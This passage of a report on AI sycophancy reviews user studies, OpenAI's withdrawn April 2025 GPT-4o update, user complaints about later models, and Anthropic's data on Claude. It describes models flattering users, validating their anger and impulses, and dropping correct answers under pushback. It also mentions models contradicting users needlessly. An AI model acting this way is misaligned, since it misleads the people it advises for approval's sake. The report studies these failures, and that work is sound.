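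People who chose the sycophantic assistant more often said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice. The challenging assistant's main disadvantage seems to have been that people felt less understood, which a designer may be able to correct. People were far more willing to return to Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot than to the blunt one, although both argued against them.

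What people say they want from an AI can differ from what they choose. In another of the paper's studies, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want when discussing a problem with either an AI or someone close to them. They cared much less about emotional support and recognition of their strengths from an AI, but cared about practical advice equally in both cases. Most people in the choice study nevertheless picked the assistant that validated them, so a designer who read only this survey might be misled into building one that advises without validating.

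### Three weeks with an assigned assistant

Three exchanges may be too few for people to tire of flattery or see the value of objections. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore ran a longer study with 1,364 people, assigning each to one of the three assistants or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship and neglecting sleep.

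People with the sycophantic assistant consistently felt more understood than people with the neutral or challenging one. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic and neutral assistants, but the paper reports no such increase for the challenging one. The middle managers in Schweiger and colleagues' experiment reacted better to organised disagreement as they gained experience, but there is little sign of that here.

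Even so, people with the challenging assistant were not clearly more likely to drop out. Overall, 15.7% of people did not complete all 12 conversations, and the rates did not differ significantly between the three assistants (*p* = .36). If the groups were equal in size, each had about 340 people, too few to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points.

The larger problem is that participants had good reasons to stay, whereas ordinary users earn nothing by staying and can switch assistants at once. The researchers paid participants about $12 an hour, plus $10 for finishing all 12 conversations. Those who found the challenging assistant annoying would have lost money by leaving and could not switch to one of the others. They also knew that the study would soon end, and in the meantime they could take their real decisions to a different chatbot.

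The result shows only that the challenging assistant was not unpleasant enough to make many people give up their pay. To measure properly how many people would stop using it, researchers could let people keep their assigned assistant after the payments stopped, make a more agreeable one equally easy to open, and count how many still used the assigned one a month later.

### Flattery, agreement and trust

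Flattery and agreement usually occur together, but they can affect trust differently. Sun and Wang (2026) varied them separately in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, the experiment on self-driving cars mentioned earlier. The chatbots that didn't adopt the participant's view kept presenting both benefits and concerns, so they were balanced rather than contrarian. The 224 participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed from 1 to 7.

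| Tone | Took the participant's side | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

People found a flattering chatbot less authentic when it agreed with them than when it stayed balanced. When the chatbot didn't flatter them, they found it more authentic if it agreed. People who thought a chatbot was authentic also trusted it more, so Sun and Wang conclude that agreement reduces trust when it comes with flattery and increases it otherwise.

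The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, because it depends on a correlation between ratings from the same questionnaire. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. Compliments had a separate benefit, since they made the chatbot seem more like a social companion, which was associated with higher trust.

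The participants' comments help to explain the pattern. Among those whose chatbot both agreed and flattered, 26 were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". But one man, whose chatbot had instructions to agree with him and did so in a neutral tone, wrote that he thought it agreed because he was making good points, not because of its programming. Agreement without flattery may do more harm because it gives people less reason to be suspicious.

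People outside the laboratory also disagree about whether validation is welcome. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some found ChatGPT's feedback meaningless once it would validate any position, while others valued the support.

Even mild disagreement can provoke resistance. In Sun and Wang's experiment, balanced chatbots provoked more reactance than those that took the participant's side (2.75 versus 2.09 on seven-point scales), though both averages were low. Some people enjoyed having their view acknowledged before hearing other views. One wrote that the chatbot "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints".

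In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 British adults discuss a proposal, such as higher taxes on the rich, with GPT-5 for a few minutes. The model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the proposal, so it agreed with some people and disagreed with others. It also had either an extroverted or an introverted personality.

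People rated the assistant as more trustworthy, competent and warm when it shared their opinion, and were more satisfied with it. The correlations were modest. The more strongly people favoured a proposal, the more they trusted an assistant that argued for it (a correlation of 0.29) and the less they trusted one that argued against it (−0.24). Matching the user's personality had no similar benefit. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted assistant about equally, while introverts trusted the introverted one less than extroverts did. Giving the assistant the user's own level of extroversion is therefore unlikely to make its disagreement more welcome.

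In Eder and colleagues' study, people thought the assistants that agreed with them were more persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Regression to the mean could explain part of the change, because the study had no control group that discussed something else. But the experiments with such a group also found that opposing arguments change people's opinions, so some of the change is probably real. How persuasive users find an assistant can therefore be a poor guide to how much it changes their opinions.

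### How much agreement people want

Most people may prefer agreement to challenge without wanting as much agreement as possible. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one. Their 1,510 American participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Each participant first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or after talking to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. Of the ordinary chatbot's arguments, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% of the more sycophantic one's.

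After each conversation, people said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision. The researchers acted on one of these choices for 1% of participants, so each answer had a small chance of counting. People chose the same chatbot 65% of the time. Extra sycophancy lowered that rate by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance (*p* < .10), and made the conversations seem slightly less useful and enjoyable. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised the rate by 5.6 points, so a better model mattered more to people than a more agreeable one.

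This finding doesn't contradict the choice study by Ibrahim and colleagues. Their participants chose between challenge, neutrality and sycophancy, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an assistant that already leaned towards the user with one that leaned further. Both results would make sense if people like moderate agreement and gain little from more of it. Neither result gives a company a commercial reason to build an assistant that opposes everyone.

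Although the ordinary chatbot mostly supported people's leanings, the decisions of those who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. On tasks with a correct answer, it reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect in either direction.

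This weakens the case for a contrarian assistant, because an assistant that people are happy to keep using can already move them away from their first inclination. Conlon and Schwardmann find that the assistant did this more when it raised more opposing arguments and stated more facts. They caution that agreement may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity, and few people identify strongly with a savings account decision.

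A much larger set of choices suggests that people like agreement but value useful answers more. These choices come from *The State of HUMAINE* by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Each person talks to two unnamed models about a subject of their choice, then picks the better one. The current results include 50,769 votes with a clear winner, across 51 models.

The more sycophantic answer won slightly more often, even after Prolific adjusted for each model's overall strength. The odds ratio was 1.12, so an answer one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival would win an otherwise even contest about 53% of the time, compared with about 56% for an answer with the same advantage in achieving the user's goal. However, another AI judged the answers' sycophancy, and none of these models was instructed to oppose its users, so a contrarian assistant could lose by much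 more.

### Who prefers a challenge, and on which tasks

Some people prefer a challenging assistant, but researchers can't yet say who they are. Cheng and colleagues found that demographics, personality and attitudes to AI did not significantly change how much people favoured the sycophantic version. In the three-week study, an agreeable personality, a strong social network or prior trust in AI advice made no significant difference to the main results. Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in how people judge answers.

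People do have consistent habits of judgement, though. Prolific found that someone who once weighed two answers in a particular way, such as choosing the friendlier one although it accomplished less, was 2.7 times as likely to do so again as chance would predict. An assistant might therefore learn more about whether a user values objections from her past choices than from her age or education.

The evidence is better on which tasks people bring to an AI. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants before most decisions whether they would rather discuss that one with a chatbot or save the conversation for later. People more often wanted to discuss complex problems and those with a correct answer, and less often wanted to discuss moral decisions or ones that depended on what other people would do. An assistant that disagrees about a tax calculation can show the user where the error is, which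 may make its objection easier to accept. But the study did not test a chatbot that challenges users, so it doesn't show whether people want disagreement on the tasks they bring to it.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice study, the preference for sycophancy did not vary significantly between topics, but all the topics were personal. Nobody has compared the same three assistants on both personal dilemmas and factual problems.

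An MIT experiment described in LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* may show whether different users benefit from different amounts of agreement. Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo first ask users how confident they are. They then separately vary numerical sycophancy, which moves an answer towards what the user believes, and verbal sycophancy, which adds praise and reassurance. They suggest that a nervous new employee might benefit from encouragement, while an experienced manager might trust an assistant more if it gave only the facts. The experiment was still under way, with no results yet.

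Separating the two kinds could help an assistant that disagrees. If a new employee estimates that a project will cost $40,000 and the records point to $60,000, the assistant could praise her method and still give the higher figure.

### Asking for disagreement

Some participants who disliked Ibrahim and colleagues' challenging assistant might have welcomed the same objections if they had asked for them. The researchers created the assistant by inserting a hidden exchange in which a user told the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning, so the model was following a request that the participants had never made.

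None of these studies tested whether people are more likely to return to a critical assistant if they asked for the criticism. Participants in Zhu and colleagues' experiment knew that an AI would argue against them, but no comparison group met the same opposition without warning. Comparing people who turn on a critical setting with people who don't would also be misleading, because the first group may already enjoy arguments. A fairer experiment would randomly assign some people to press a button requesting criticism, give everyone else the same criticism without the button, and compare how many in each group return without being paid.

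Many people might never ask an assistant to disagree with them, even if asking helped. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a menu of styles would reduce sycophancy much, because most people in their study chose the assistant that agreed with them when given such a choice. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study tended to do the same.

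## What deployed assistants show about disagreement

Most experiments end after a few conversations, but companies that run assistants can watch how hundreds of millions of people react over months. They publish little of what they learn. The best-documented case is from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the updated model agreed with people too much.

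### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

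In training, OpenAI has a model write responses to a prompt, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

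An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose a man asks whether to quit his job tomorrow without a plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If thumbs count for 30%, the frank answer wins 7.1 to 6.9. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8. A developer could raise the weight in small steps and notice nothing wrong until the flattering answer started to win.

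OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and didn't report what happened when it trained the model without the thumbs signal.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people using the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Results on the company's standard tests also looked good, though none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

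The result fits the experiments in which people preferred agreeable assistants, but adds little to them. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so people may have liked it for other reasons, and OpenAI published no figures from the test. Ratings capture only how people feel at the time. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In rare cases the conversations undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and the people affected rated those conversations positively at first.

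In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would test for sycophancy before each release and block a launch over bad behaviour even when users' ratings were good. A corrective assistant needs that kind of protection, because users will probably give it fewer thumbs-up when it tells them they are wrong, and a company that relied on ratings alone would train it to stop correcting them.

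### Protests over the loss of GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 and agreed with people less. The Ukrainian news site Internetua reports that the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in OpenAI's own tests.

Users began complaining almost at once, but for several reasons. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that OpenAI had removed the option to choose older models. For some users, the main problem was that the change disrupted their work. Someone who had built a routine around GPT-4o could have been just as angry if GPT-5 had flattered her more.

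OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, then retired it for good in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work and had preferred the older model's warmth and conversational style. Users protested again after the retirement, and *Fortune* reporter Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributed the protest partly to the newer model's colder personality.

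These users were asking for warmth, which an assistant can offer while disagreeing, as Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot did. The protesters weren't defending the April 2025 update, which OpenAI had withdrawn long before. Some may have missed being agreed with and called it warmth, but it's impossible to tell from their complaints.

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If one user in 20 could select it, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Many subscribers who didn't choose it may have just kept the default. The figure does suggest that the protesters were a small minority, though in a product this popular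 that can still mean several hundred thousand people.

### Complaints about needless contradiction

The next complaints were about manner. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published in March, OpenAI conceded that its previous everyday model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could seem preachy and overbearing. When someone asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, the model began by assuring them that they weren't broken. This is an unwanted assumption about a person's feelings and has little to do with disagreement.

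GPT-5.3 Instant was meant to fix this, but some people found that it argued with them. In *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, one user describes adding careful qualifications to a claim, which the model ignored and then presented as a correction. It typically replied that the user was "only half right".

Suppose the shop owner from earlier writes, "The price rise may have cost us some customers, though slow deliveries probably did too." An assistant that replied, "That's only half right, because deliveries may also have played a part," would be contradicting the owner needlessly, since the owner had already said so. It would be more useful to reply, "Customers who got their orders on time left at the same rate as those who didn't, so deliveries probably weren't the cause."

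The user who first complained wanted disagreement that addressed what they had written. Another wanted to keep objections that tested an idea properly, and said some had improved their thinking without changing their conclusion. A third missed the enthusiasm of earlier models. Even in this short thread, only some of the resistance was to disagreement itself.

The complaint points to a problem for contrarian assistants in particular. When a user makes a carefully qualified claim, there is little to oppose, so an assistant that must oppose something is likely to attack a stronger claim than she made, and she will notice.

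These posts are thin evidence of how often ChatGPT behaved that way, because they come from a handful of people annoyed enough to write them. In July 2026 another user complained of ChatGPT's "opposition bias" in *How To Solve ChatGPT Opposition Bias?*, a thread on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face. A reply warned that the complaint seemed to combine several faults, such as volunteering the other side of an argument, reopening settled points and failing to do the task. These may have different causes. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports the opposite complaint, that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, although the writer's five tests suggested otherwise.

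### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The February 2025 version allowed the assistant to push back politely when a request conflicts with its principles or with the user's best interests. The Decoder quotes the company as wanting its models to behave like "a firm sounding board" instead of a sponge that hands out praise. A revision that October, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, added examples of how the model should respond to people who are distressed or hold ungrounded beliefs. It should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or harmful ideas.

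In its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic wants Claude to be diplomatic, but not at the expense of honesty, and to avoid giving deliberately vague answers just to placate someone. It also wants Claude to avoid sycophancy out of concern for people's wellbeing. OpenAI's wording permits disagreement, while Anthropic's comes closer to requiring it because Anthropic also treats deliberate vagueness as a failure.

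Both companies describe a corrective assistant. Neither asks its model to oppose a view that the model would otherwise endorse, and doing so without telling the user would be hard to reconcile with rules about honesty. A user who asks for a devil's advocate is in a different position because she knows the opposition is deliberate.

Published rules are also only intentions. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update.

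### Settings for people who want a challenge

After withdrawing that update, OpenAI promised to let people choose between several default personalities. By January 2026, users could pick a base style, such as Friendly, and adjust qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm. These settings mostly control the assistant's tone, so a user who turns the warmth down may get the same agreement in cooler language.

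Someone who wants objections can ask for them more directly in custom instructions, which ChatGPT applies to every conversation. She might write, "Before you help with a plan, give me the strongest reason not to do it." This meets the consent condition that Cai and colleagues set for antagonistic AI, but she has to think of writing the instruction.

OpenAI's retirement notice gives the number of people who chose GPT-4o but not the number who chose each style. Counts by style would be an imperfect guide to whether people want disagreement, since someone may pick a blunt style to get shorter answers.

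### How Claude responds when people push back

Anthropic has published better figures on disagreement in ordinary use. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and used software to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another Claude model then graded the replies for sycophancy.

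| Conversations asking for guidance | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All | 9% |
| About relationships | 25% |
| About spirituality | 38% |
| User pushed back | 18% |
| User did not push back | 9% |

People pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. This difference can explain only a little of why Claude was more sycophantic about relationships, though Anthropic offers it as one reason. If pushback raises the rate of sycophancy from 9% to 18% whatever the subject, six extra percentage points of pushback would add only about half a percentage point of sycophancy. Claude must also have been responding to something else, perhaps to hearing only one side of a quarrel.

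The doubling may be partly a result of how it was measured. The judging model's criteria included whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and Claude could hardly fail that criterion if nobody challenged it.

Still, Claude avoided sycophancy in 82% of the conversations where people pushed back. The figures are less useful for judging how people take disagreement, because people who argue with Claude are still talking to it, and the data don't distinguish users who leave irritated from users who leave satisfied.

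Anthropic used the patterns it found to write practice scenarios for its next models. It then tested those models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, though Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios.

One of its examples shows how a model can hold a position. A person asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 conceded that the messages weren't clingy, but supported the rest of its answer by pointing out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

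### Whether a model keeps disagreeing

An assistant told to challenge people stops being useful if it gives in whenever they persist. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested whether a model gives in this way by having one copy of Qwen3 defend a position for ten rounds while another copy argued against it. The defender could maintain its position or reconsider.

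The odds that the defender had switched to the opposite view rose by about 65% with each round, so a 10% chance of having switched would become about 15% one round later. Giving the defender a profile of its opponent made no significant difference, but the defender switched more often when the opponent built its rebuttals around invented personal experience.

The researchers found the same in a test where the model had to defend a user's long-term goal against what she wanted at the moment. For example, a user who wants to avoid injury but also wants to train hard every day would be more likely to win the model over by describing how wonderful she felt after a week without rest than by making the same case in general terms.

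Some of these changes of position may have been reasonable, since the defender was free to accept a good argument and the debate topics had no agreed answer. Kelley and Riedl also tested only one model in this part of the work, without human participants. A model with firmer instructions might keep its position longer. However, Kelley and Riedl cite earlier research in which models drifted away from an assigned role during long conversations. This drift would affect a contrarian assistant too.

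The researchers also gave nine models invented details about the user and compared single replies with and without those details. When users asked for advice, the details made eight of the nine models more likely to question the user's framing of the problem. In debates, the details made the models more open to the user's opinion. An assistant that knows a lot about a user may therefore question them more when they ask what to do and less when they argue for something.

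Evidence from real conversations is less encouraging. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes a study in which 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. Context from those conversations made four of five models more agreeable, and the largest increase came when a model stored a short profile of the user. The sample was small, but the conversations were genuine. The effect matters more as memory becomes standard. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced a default model that makes more use of earlier chats.

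Models can also abandon plain facts. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed correct answers about climate change from 15 models. All 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth then ran a similar test in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only one of the three gave way. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) covers another study, which found that several rounds of pressure could get a chatbot to say the Earth is flat. The University of Cincinnati, where some of the researchers work, says AI companies have made substantial changes since then, so the older results may overstate the problem in current products.

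Assistants that still give in to persistent users do the most harm to the people a contrarian assistant is supposed to help. Someone with a strong confirmation bias is more likely than most to keep arguing, and she may take the assistant's concession as proof that she was right. If persistence works equally well for true and false claims, the concession is not evidence that her claim is true.

### Whether disagreement makes people switch

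None of this evidence tracks whether individual users were more likely to leave if their assistant disagreed with them. The closest claim is from Data Phoenix, which says GPT-5.2's tone reportedly led people to cancel their subscriptions. It gives no figures, and the complaint was that the chatbot made assumptions about people's state of mind.

Subscription figures from around the time of a release would be hard to interpret even if companies published them. GPT-5.3 Instant had fewer caveats and made fewer factual errors than its predecessor. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models eight days after releasing it, and adjusted the tone of its everyday models on 22 January, 10 February and 16 March. A subscriber who left in late March might have disliked being contradicted, missed GPT-5.1 or found a better product elsewhere.

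Public complaints have a different flaw. People who welcome an objection have little reason to post about it, and people who switch assistants usually don't say why. Complaints can show what annoys some users, but not how many leave because an assistant disagreed with them.

A company could measure this by randomly giving some users a version of the same model that differs only in correcting them more often, then counting how many in each group still use the assistant several months later. OpenAI already compares versions this way before a release. The comparison would need to run much longer than it probably did in April 2025, because people who resent a correction at first may be glad of it once they see how their decision turned out.
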